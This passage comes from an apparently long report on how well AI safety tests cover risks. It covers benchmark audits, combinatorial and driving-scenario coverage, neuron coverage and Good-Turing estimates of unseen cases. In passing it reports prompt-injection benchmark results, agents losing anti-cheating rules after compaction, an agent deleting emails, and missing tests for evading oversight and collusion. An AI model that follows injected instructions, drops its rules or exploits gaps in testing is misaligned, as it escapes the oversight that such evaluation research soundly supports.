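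Agents can lose instructions when their conversation is compacted into a summary, and ordinary benchmarks can include compaction without revealing this. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long research and programming tasks and varied how early compaction happened. This made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But one benchmark also gave the agents three rules against cheating, and on average about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The scores held up because the goal never changed, no user intervened and the agent could reread its work from disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions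 of what to build.

### Benchmarks compared with laws and policies

Other auditors start from an official list of risks and look for benchmarks that test them. An early example, *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), compiled 45 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, then compared them with three leading benchmarks of the time, one of which combined eight older ones. The three benchmarks covered 12, 23 and 32 of the categories, and 21 categories appeared in at most one benchmark. All three omitted automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, although regulators in the EU, the US and China had named it as a concern.

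The European Union now has a more specific list of risks. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice describes how. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but that a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The code names four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also lists model capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to them.

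In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to 22 of these capabilities and tendencies. No questions matched five of the 22: evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination between AI systems. By the team's count, 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for weapons, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

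Both the zeros and the 88.2% need caution because they depend on which benchmarks the team chose and how it classified the questions. The team deliberately studied benchmarks that developers commonly report, and 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Specialised tests existed elsewhere, such as RepliBench, which tests self-replication, also dates from 2025, and is one of the 40 benchmarks in the agent audit. The 88.2% is high because the team treated hallucination as a component of manipulation and counted ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

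The model's labels closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but this gives little assurance that its labels are accurate for rare categories. It assigned only 17 of the 194,955 questions to weapons capabilities, so a sample of that size would probably include none of them.

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) assembled 19 public benchmarks in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Together, these address all four of the code's main risks, which closes the gap on a simple checklist. But the researchers caution that some harms may still be weakly represented or absent, and that experts may disagree about which benchmarks apply to which risk.

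### Why the same situations go missing

People can only write tests for risks they think of. Zeng and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks took their categories from previous research, intuition and common sense. Regulations and company policies produced a longer list, but it too contained only risks that somebody had already written down. The email experiment came after a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails. Rare combinations are especially easy to miss. A list of harms for the refund agent would surely include unauthorised payments, but it would be unlikely to mention stale data, a closed account and conflicting instructions together, because none of them causes the failure alone.

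Test designers also select for difficulty, since a test that every model passes can't rank models. When Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on InjecAgent, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, they chose its harder setting because most models had almost no failures on the basic one. Even on that setting, ten of the twelve had no failures in 50 cases. Zeng and colleagues rewrote prompts in unusual dialects, or added claims of expert support, partly to get past safety training more often. Selecting for difficulty makes sense for comparing models, but it removes ordinary scenarios in which failures are rare. For example, the routine request that triggers the late-parcel fault in one response in 50,000 would look too easy to include.

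If a benchmark's questions change, nobody can tell whether this year's model is better than last year's or the test has become easier, so people have good reason to keep the questions fixed. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks they reviewed use fixed data. Scenarios missing from the original set therefore stay missing, and newer models may have seen the questions in training. Because of this possible exposure, Emmerson and colleagues base their final scores only on answers to modified versions of the questions.

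Money and time matter more when testing agents. A realistic test needs working tools, accounts and databases, which the tester must restore after every run. Li, Fung and colleagues report that ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real test environment. This saves time but reduces accuracy, as human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures it identified to be realistic. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 34 use simplified isolated environments, four run real tools in isolated containers and one uses live websites. Salle and colleagues also had to cut down their experiments, using three of the 20 papers in one benchmark and a small part of another, in which a single run can occupy a high-end AI chip for ten hours.

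The effect of realism on the results is less certain. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that simple environments make agents look safer, and compare a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu with 50% to 86% in OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools. But the two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of realism from that of the tasks.

Test suites favour scenarios with a clear outcome because these are easier to grade. A program can easily check whether an agent sent a forbidden payment, but not whether it should have asked another question before acting on an ambiguous request. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 28 rely on fixed rules for scoring and only three assess an agent's underlying tendencies. Language models can grade less clear-cut cases, but Colosseum, a benchmark for collusion, found that a language-model judge was not enough to detect it. The evidence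 that ease of grading influences which scenarios are included is indirect, because the audits record how benchmarks score their scenarios, not which scenarios their developers discarded.

Even when a test suite includes a dangerous scenario, an average score can hide a model's failure on it. Zeng and colleagues found that models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category, but many models often complied when the target was a person's gender, occupation or genetic information. Their benchmark divides its 45 categories into 314 narrower ones with about 18 prompts each, so complying with every prompt in one of them would lower a model's overall score by only 0.3 percentage points.

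Emmerson and colleagues give each test item in five modified forms, four with changes such as new wording or framing and one set in a simulated workplace. When they count only the worst of the five responses, the scores of 18 models fall by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop would occur even if no form were more likely to cause a failure than another. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each form would pass all five only 59% of the time, a drop of 31 points. The worst-case score therefore measures how often a model fails at least one form of an item, but not whether particular forms cause the failures. A tester would have to repeat each form several times to find out.

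### When a category has a benchmark

The auditors count a category as covered if at least one benchmark addresses it, even if nobody knows what share of the category's scenarios that benchmark tests. A category marked as covered may therefore still have untested scenarios. The audit found seven benchmarks for memory risks and none for the loss of safety instructions. For loss of control, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that warning signs often come from artificial settings that may not resemble deployment.

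The small number of prompts is a problem too. Each of AIR-Bench's narrow categories has about 18 prompts, made up of about six originals and two variations of each. By the same calculation as for Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, a model that refuses all 18 could still comply with up to 15% of such requests, or up to 39% if only the six originals count as independent.

Two benchmarks for the same risk can also disagree completely. Li, Fung and colleagues report that hidden malicious instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a benchmark called AgentDojo, and never on InjecAgent. If that is right, a developer could make these models look perfectly safe or completely unsafe by choosing the benchmark. However, the AgentDojo result needs checking, because someone may have read the score the wrong way round. Reversing it would fit with the finding that the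 same three models were among the safest at refusing harmful requests. The auditors point out that the ranking was similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but it would be just as consistent if the score were reversed.

A benchmark designer can fairly reply that a narrow test was never meant to cover a whole category. Narrowness is often what makes a result interpretable. Wang and colleagues built many of their long conversations by joining unrelated ones together, sometimes more than a hundred at a time, which hardly resembles normal use. But this let them insert the same instruction at different places and change one condition at a time. They could then test a remedy, which was to store instructions separately from the summary, and show that it raised retention above 90%. A sample of real sessions would have been more realistic but much harder to learn from. (They also checked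 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no summarising method they tested kept more than 28.6% of them.)

A small, carefully designed test can also be more useful than a large one that measures the same risk only incidentally. Prandi and colleagues consider the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, written to provoke false statements, a better test of hallucination than the 88,648 MMLU questions that their method assigned to the same category.

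The designer's reply is right, but it doesn't justify the inference that people draw from the benchmark. A score on a narrow test becomes misleading when a developer or regulator uses it to conclude that a whole category has been covered. Benchmark authors could make this mistake harder by listing what they exclude, as about a third already do. For example, the compaction tests could show the shop whether "never refund a closed account" remains in a summary, but not whether the agent obeys that rule when its data are stale and another instruction contradicts the rule.

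## Coverage: measuring how much of a defined scenario space has been tested

The benchmark auditors counted a category of risk as covered if at least one benchmark addressed it. Engineers who test software and vehicles define coverage more strictly, as the share of a defined list that a suite has tested, so a coverage figure means little without the list it was measured against. The scripted suite of 1,080 conversations covers 100% of the refund agent's scenario space. If the shop adds a seventh factor to that space, whether the customer is lying, the number of combinations doubles to 2,160 and the same suite covers 50% of them.

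*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two requirements for a coverage metric from earlier work on testing robots: a tester must be able to calculate it as a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven can't be expressed as a percentage of a total, because there is no limit to how many a car could drive. The number of failures found can't be either, because nobody knows how many exist.

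### Pairs and triples of factor values

A tester can run all 1,080 of the refund agent's combinations, but not the 3.8 trillion that twenty more factors would create. The usual compromise is to cover every combination of a few factors at a time. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the formal definition. Choose a number of factors, *t*. Let *D*ᵗ be the set of *t*-way value combinations that appear somewhere in suite *D*, and *U*ᵗ the set of all valid ones. The suite's *t*-way coverage is

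$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

With *t* = 2, the items on the list are pairs such as "Japanese, double charge" or "stale data, closed account". The refund agent's six factors form 15 pairs of factors. Multiplying the two factors' numbers of values in each pair and adding the results gives 164 pairs of values. Every conversation has a value for all six factors, so it covers 15 of the 164. The suite needs at least 20 conversations to cover them all, because language and request type alone form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs and a conversation can contain only one of those. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 conversations.

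| Target | Combinations to cover | Exercised by one conversation | Conversations needed | Certain to trigger the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 20 | 6 | at least 5 | no |
| Every pair | 164 | 15 | at least 20 | no |
| Every triple | 706 | 20 | at least 60 | yes |
| Everything | 1,080 | 1 | 1,080 | yes |

A suite that covers every *t*-way combination is a covering array. For the refund agent's pairs, 20 conversations are in fact enough, and a tester can arrange them so that none triggers the forbidden refund. The fault needs stale data, a closed account and conflicting instructions together, and three conversations can cover all three pairs without ever combining the three values:

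| Tool state | Account | Instructions | Forbidden refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stale data | closed | consistent | no |
| stale data | open | conflicting | no |
| current data | closed | conflicting | no |

An all-pairs suite of 20 conversations usually contains about two with both stale data and a closed account. If the instructions in each are equally likely to be consistent or conflicting, the suite misses the fault about a quarter of the time. Twenty conversations with values drawn evenly at random would cover about 82% of the pairs and miss the fault 32% of the time. The all-pairs suite is therefore only slightly better than random selection at finding a fault that needs three factors, but it always finds one that needs only two.

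The reduction in tests becomes much larger as factors are added, because the smallest covering array grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. A few dozen conversations could cover every pair of factor values in the space of 3.8 trillion combinations.

Testers also have to remove impossible combinations from the denominator, or coverage could never reach 100%. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use the example of software that runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. A compatibility rule excludes two of the 36 configurations, and nine tests cover every permitted pair of options in the other 34.

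The definition counts a combination as covered after one run, but Cody and colleagues point out that one run may not be enough for machine learning. A test suite could cover every triple and still almost certainly miss the refund agent's late-parcel fault.

### How many factors a failure needs

The case for covering arrays rests on the observation that most faults in ordinary software depend on only a few factors. Qin and colleagues summarise studies by Kuhn and others of fault reports, which found that all-pairs testing could have detected over 70% of the faults, all-triples testing about 90%, and testing all combinations of six factors nearly all of them. The refund agent's fault would be among the roughly 20% that all-triples testing detects but all-pairs testing does not.

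These figures come from faults that somebody found and reported. A fault that needs eight unusual conditions at once may never appear in a report, so the true share of complicated faults is probably higher. The figures also give every fault equal weight, regardless of how much damage it does.

There is less reason to expect this pattern in a neural network. Ordinary code often fails because a line that checks two or three conditions is wrong, whereas a network computes its output from the whole input at once. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) offer some evidence that simple tests still reveal a lot. They disturbed the inputs to five image and language classification tasks in several ways, such as blurring a picture and changing its brightness. If a model is right 90% of the time under one disturbance and 80% under another, and the two act independently, it should be right 72%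 of the time under both. The team fitted a statistical model to the departures from this rule, using only tests with one or two disturbances. It then predicted average accuracy under three or four disturbances with an error below 7%, and the procedure needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model.

That is useful for estimating average accuracy but does little to detect rare failures, because a combination that causes one error in 10,000 inputs changes the average by far less than the 7% margin.

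### Coverage on the road

A vehicle's speed and its distance to the next car can take any value in a range, so the number of concrete scenarios is practically infinite and no test suite covers a measurable share of them. Engineers therefore count coarser units, either functional scenarios (such as cut-ins, overtaking and emergency braking) or bins made by dividing each range in a logical scenario. They start by breaking down the operational design domain, often with a six-layer model from the German PEGASUS project. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists the layers as road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information.

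De Gelder and colleagues distinguish two quantities that are both called coverage. Domain coverage is how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover. Data coverage is how much of the driving data the scenario categories cover. A fleet that drove only in sunshine could have excellent data coverage but poor domain coverage, because its recorded scenarios would include no other weather.

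To calculate domain coverage, the tester lists a set *L* of tags for the relevant features of the domain and a set *C* of scenario categories. Let *N*(*l*, *c*) be the number of recorded scenarios of category *c* with tag *l*, and *n* the number required of each. Then

$$\text{domain coverage}=\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{c\in C}\min\bigl(n,\,N(l,c)\bigr).$$

The minimum stops a surplus of common scenarios from making up for missing ones. With *n* = 1, this is two-way coverage of tags and categories. A larger *n* partly solves the problem of counting a combination as covered after one run.

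The simplest measure of data coverage is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario. If many moments belong to none, the list of scenario categories is probably incomplete.

De Gelder and colleagues applied both to drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, using 18 tags and 10 categories. Each of the 180 tag-category pairings occurred at least 12 times, so domain coverage was 100% for any *n* up to 12. But the tags described only the types, positions and movements of surrounding vehicles, so the 100% does not measure coverage of rain, darkness or roadworks.

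Data coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the moments, no other vehicle fitted any of the 10 categories, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. That addition seems reasonable, but it also shows how easily changing the categories can raise the figure. De Gelder and colleagues note that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would cover every moment of any recording and describe almost nothing. They also measure the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario, which is harder to raise with vague categories. This measure showed that the list mostly left out vehicles behind the car and those two lanes away.

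*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its list of 95 conflict types from a large American study of human drivers, and trains a model to recognise which of them occur in a vehicle's recordings. This prevents developers from choosing a list that is easy to cover, although a list based on human driving may leave out situations that only automated vehicles get into. Shinde and colleagues point out that an operational design domain specifies conditions but not the behaviours a vehicle must perform in them, so a test suite could cover every road type and every kind of weather without a single left turn across oncoming traffic. They propose combining the conditions with a list of 21 behaviours.

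### Full bins and empty combinations

The difference that a denominator can make is clearest in a simulation study by Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*. They generated 1,024 dangerous situations for a simulated car and described them by five parameters, each divided into bins:

| Parameter | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20–50 km/h | 7 |
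| Pedestrian's or cyclist's speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 5 |
| Angle of approach | 30–100 degrees | 8 |
| Starting distance | 10–50 m | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 0–5 s | 6 |

Their coverage index takes the share of bins tested for each parameter and averages the five shares. Every bin contained at least one test, so the index was 1.0. They interpret this as comprehensive exploration of the parameter space.

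The bins form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 joint combinations. Only 512 of the 1,024 tests count towards coverage, because the others involved no pedestrian or cyclist and so had no walking or cycling speed to vary. Even if each of those 512 tests used a different combination, they would cover 3.4% of the combinations.

Nine well-chosen tests would also have scored 1.0, the same score as all 15,120, since the parameter with the most bins has nine. Covering every pair of bins would take at least 72 tests and every triple at least 504, so the 512 relevant tests might have covered all the pairs and most of the triples, but the index doesn't measure this. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they considered critical. That figure is more informative than the index, although it depends on which combinations they chose.

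Testing one parameter at a time is a problem here because the danger clearly depends on combinations of parameters. A pedestrian who appears 10 metres away poses a very different problem at 50 km/h than at 20 km/h. Testing every combination was also feasible. Each run took 20 to 25 seconds, so running all 15,120 combinations once would have taken about four days on one computer.

The index follows common practice. Developers of automated vehicles mostly assess coverage for each factor separately, or for combinations of two or three, according to Mühlenstädt and Bause. They propose describing a traffic scene as a graph, with vehicles as points and relations such as "follows" or "drives beside" as lines between them. A tester can then search the scenes for typical patterns and calculate the share of vehicles that belong to one of these patterns. The graph preserves relations between several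 vehicles, which are lost when each factor is binned separately, but somebody still has to draw up the list of patterns.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Safety testers want to find failures, and coverage is only a proxy for that. For ordinary software, it is a fairly good proxy. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects.

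The first popular coverage measure for neural networks did much worse. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs, is nearly useless for a network because almost any input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test activates above a threshold. The measure had some intuitive appeal. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that large parts of the networks were untested.

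A tester can reach 100% neuron coverage without testing much. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes a demonstration in which 25 randomly chosen digit images, slightly altered, activated every neuron in a network. Researchers responded with finer criteria, including one that divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this criterion and reports that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several criteria with the number of faults that test suites exposed and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. For one criterion, which measures how unusual a network's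 internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data, coverage and faults were positively correlated in only three of 30 configurations.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison between searching for inputs that raise neuron coverage and searching directly for errors. The direct methods, which calculate which small change to an input would push the network towards a wrong answer, again found more defects. But retraining the networks on those errors did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had found, so that search seems to reach some failures that the direct methods miss.

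The dispute continues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a newer criterion. For language models, *RACC* (2026) counts patterns of internal activity associated with safety instead of individual neurons. It uses a set of harmful prompts to identify these patterns, then measures how many of them a suite of jailbreak prompts covers. This ties the denominator to the failures of interest, but a kind of harm missing from the initial prompts may also be missing from the denominator.

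Cody and colleagues leave the network's interior alone and compare the test data with the training data. If *A* is the set of *t*-way combinations in the test data and *B* the set in the training data, their set-difference coverage is the share of *A* that is missing from *B*:

$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}.$$

Coverage can be measured by checking whether the combinations of factor values in a test also occurred in training, with a value of 0 meaning that they all did. In one experiment, a network trained on upright digits was tested on rotated ones. The factors were the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and a summary of its appearance produced by a second network. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the first network recognised 49% of the images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair.

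So images with new combinations were harder. The overall share of new pairs was much less informative, because it stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees of rotation to 17% at 90 degrees. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, did rise as accuracy fell. The result also depended heavily on the appearance factor, which the team added because the other factors hardly change with rotation. Without it, they found no correlation between coverage and error, so coverage predicted failure only when the list of factors included one related to the cause.

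In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried the method on six other data sets, from wine chemistry to cancer diagnosis, and found that its usefulness varied considerably across them. Automatically learning better factors from the data strengthened the link between coverage and errors in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no difference in five and weakened it in three. For driving, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) counted how often each type of traffic scene occurred in a planner's training data in *What Did I Learn?*, and gave less credit for complex scenes, which presumably take more practice. The resulting score correlated with the planner's performance.

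### When separate tests pass and combined tests fail

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what a reduced suite misses. Wan and Wang tested models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they prepared 20 altered pictures (five kinds of disturbance, such as blur, at four strengths) and 20 altered questions (five kinds, such as typing errors, at four strengths), then ran all 400 combinations. With the complete results, they could count the failures that any smaller suite would have missed.

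Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one test that combined alterations on 28.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 tests with a single alteration. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8%. The average failure rate per combined test was about 0.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.4% for Qwen3-VL. In one example, the model answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question had a few misread characters, but "Brown" when both alterations were present. It still passed all 25 tests that combined the strongest version of each alteration.

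These failures are unlikely to be noise. The models always chose their most likely next word, and when Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched tests that had passed failed when rerun. All four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

With a budget of 25 combined tests per question, the choice of tests made a large difference to the share of vulnerable questions found:

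| How the tester picks 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| All-pairs covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% | 68% |
| Where other models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice by 9 to 13 points, but even the best of 64 arrays lost to the crude rule of testing the strongest disturbances first. Failures were more common at certain strengths and in certain combinations, and a covering array spreads its tests evenly even if the tester knows this. Using knowledge from other models worked better still, but collecting it took hundreds of thousands of model runs. A developer who has already tested earlier models in full can use those results for the next one.

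The experiment also shows that what counts as "all pairs" depends on how the tester defines the factors. Wan and Wang used four factors: the kind and strength of the picture disturbance, and the kind and strength of the question disturbance. 25 tests cover all pairs of these. If the tester instead treats the altered picture as one factor with 20 values and the altered question as another, covering all pairs takes all 400 tests and misses nothing. Both suites would have 100% pairwise coverage of the same space.

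### Factors for open-ended language

Factors are hardest to choose when the input is free text, because the factors of a sentence are much less obvious than those of a driving scenario, such as the car's speed. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) use three groups of factors in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*: style (such as politeness and slang), content (such as the type of harm, or the restaurant the user wants) and disturbances (such as missing words and typing errors). A language model then turns each combination of values into a request. The spaces range from 5,600 combinations for a safety test of chatbots to 1.87 billion for an assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating.

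Several methods each had two hours to find failures. One covered combinations of four factors, one chose combinations at random, and one was a guided search that kept modifying the requests that came closest to causing a failure. In the safety test, the four-factor method mostly did about as well as random choice. Against GPT-4o, for example, it found 79 failures on average, compared with 77 for random choice and 216 for the guided search. Results for navigation requests were similar.

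Four-way coverage had a clear advantage in one system, an open-source car-control assistant, where it found 1.6 to 3.2 times as many failures as random choice. The advantage mostly vanished on a BMW prototype with the same kinds of factors, so having factors that describe definite things, such as whether a window is open, does not seem to explain it. The extra failures were also rather alike. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by similarity and compared samples of equal size, those from the four-way suites fell into 28% of the groups and those from random testing into 54%.

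A list of factors for language has two further weaknesses. First, the generated text may not match the values it is supposed to express. Human experts judged about 94% of a sample of the generated navigation requests valid, so the real coverage is a little lower than the recorded coverage. Second, and more seriously, the wording can matter in ways no factor describes. Angell and colleagues' rewordings could make a very rare harmful answer fairly common, and a suite that counts a question as covered after one phrasing would probably miss this.

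For AI agents, several groups count something with a definite number of items instead of describing the language. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines five coverage fractions for an agent, the simplest of which is the share of its tools that the test suite makes it use. In *Agent Seer* (2026), automatically generated scenarios used every tool in six sets of 14 to 56 tools, but only 56% of the tools in a set of 64. Full tool coverage is easy to calculate and easy to achieve. If the refund agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays, a single successful refund gives 100%. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones.

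Another option is to count branches in the ordinary code around the model, where the program's next step depends on what the model produced. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the existing tests of such programs. Of 98 conditions that control how an agent's steps fit together, the tests fully covered 14 and left 62 entirely uncovered. Coverage was only slightly better for conditions that depend on the agent's accumulated state, with about 22% fully covered. These conditions, such as whether data from an earlier step is stale, are hard to test because the tester has to recreate everything that happened beforehand.

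A tester can also take the denominator from written rules. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted 56 safety claims from two system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Only 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned its internal behaviour or the developer's own evaluations, which an outsider can't reproduce. An outside tester who checked every testable claim could report 100% coverage of the testable claims, or 52% coverage of all 56.

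*PROBE* (2026) trains a model to act as an auditor that tries to make a customer-service agent break the 20 policies it must follow. A coverage of 60% means that the auditor got the agent to violate 12 of the 20 policies at least once in 50 conversations. This is a good way to compare auditors, because repeating an easy violation doesn't increase coverage. But coverage usually means the share of policies tested, whether or not the agent violates them. A suite that thoroughly tested all 20 policies on a perfectly obedient agent would score zero by *PROBE*'s measure, and a developer who saw only the percentage might mistake that for a lack of testing.

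No complete list of unsafe behaviours exists. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derived safety rules from existing agent benchmarks, then generated new test cases to find unsafe behaviour that the rules didn't prevent. As the number of cases grew from 10 to 100, the search found a wider range of unsafe patterns, though each additional case added less. The paper concludes that complete coverage is unattainable in practice.

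## Unseen probability: estimating how much has not yet been encountered

A coverage figure needs a complete list of scenarios to divide by, and for an open-ended system nobody has one. But a tester with a random sample of real conversations can still estimate how likely the next one is to be of a type that the sample doesn't contain. This probability is the unseen mass, which statisticians also call the missing mass. If *P*(*x*) is the share of deployment that consists of type *x*, then

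$$U=\sum_{x\ \text{not in the sample}} P(x).$$

Unseen mass can differ greatly from coverage because it weights each missing type by how often it occurs. Of the refund agent's 1,080 combinations, 840 include stale data, a closed account or conflicting instructions. These 840 make up at most 0.8% of real conversations. A sample that contained only the other 240 would therefore cover 22% of the combinations but have an unseen mass of at most 0.8%.

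### The Good-Turing estimate

Computing *U* directly would require knowing the shares of types nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good avoided this problem while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher by estimating the unseen mass as *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the size of the sample and *f*₁ is the number of types that occur in it exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* retells this history for software testers.

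To see why this works, we can remove one conversation from the sample. If its type occurs only once in the full sample, and only then, it would have been a discovery for a tester who had seen the other *n* − 1. Repeating this for every conversation gives *f*₁ discoveries in *n* trials. If the conversations are independent draws from the same distribution, each trial is a reasonable approximation of drawing the next real conversation.

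The algebra is short. A type with share *P*(*x*) occurs exactly once with probability *nP*(*x*)(1 − *P*(*x*))^(*n*−1), so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_x P(x)\,(1-P(x))^{n-1}.$$

The factor (1 − *P*(*x*))^(*n*−1) is the chance that type *x* hasn't appeared in *n* − 1 conversations, so the right-hand side is the expected unseen mass after *n* − 1 conversations instead of *n*. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

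Suppose the shop draws 1,000 conversations at random from its logs and sorts them into types. Sixty types occur once and 20 occur twice. The estimated unseen mass is 60/1,000, or 6%, which would be 600,000 of the shop's conversations a day.

The usual large-sample formula gives the 6% estimate a margin of error of about two percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution. For 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 16 points, which is too large to be useful here. Reducing the error to one point would take about 260,000 conversations.

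The same counts give a lower bound on the number of unseen types, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{999}{1000}\cdot\frac{60^2}{2\times 20}\approx 90.$$

When many types occur once and few occur twice, most of those seen once must be so rare that they appeared in the sample by luck, and many similarly rare types must be missing from it. The formula is exact, in terms of expected counts, if all types are equally common, and otherwise the true number is higher. Ninety unseen types with a total share of 6% would each occur about once in 1,500 conversations. But there could also be thousands of much rarer types, which would hardly change *f*₁ or *f*₂.

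### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists have used these formulas for decades to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on millions of machine-generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and its species is the path it takes through the code, together with whether it causes a crash. The ratio *f*₁/*n* estimates the discovery probability, the chance that the next input belongs to a species not yet seen. Residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far. If every bug would count as a new species, the residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability.

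Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
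| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL normally displays the time since it last found a new path, which here would suggest stopping after 12 hours and continuing after 24. The estimates support doing the opposite. Böhme let the fuzzer run for a week anyway, but the estimated share of paths found rose only to 99.7%, and the fuzzer still found no crash.

The discovery probability is a rather loose upper limit on the residual risk, though. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would limit the crash rate after 124.8 million inputs without a crash to 2.4 in 100 million, about thirty times lower than the discovery probability.

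Unseen mass is more useful when the scenario types come from logs and the verdicts come from separate tests. Suppose the shop takes the types in its 1,000 logged conversations and tests each one thoroughly in simulation. Writing *p*(*x*) for the probability that type *x* produces a failure,

$$\text{rate in deployment}\;\le\sum_{x\ \text{in the sample}}P(x)\,p(x)\;+\;U.$$

The shop can make the first term as certain as it likes by running more simulations, but the second term stays at about 6% until someone collects more logs, because the shop has no test results for the conversations it covers.

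### When the search adapts to its discoveries

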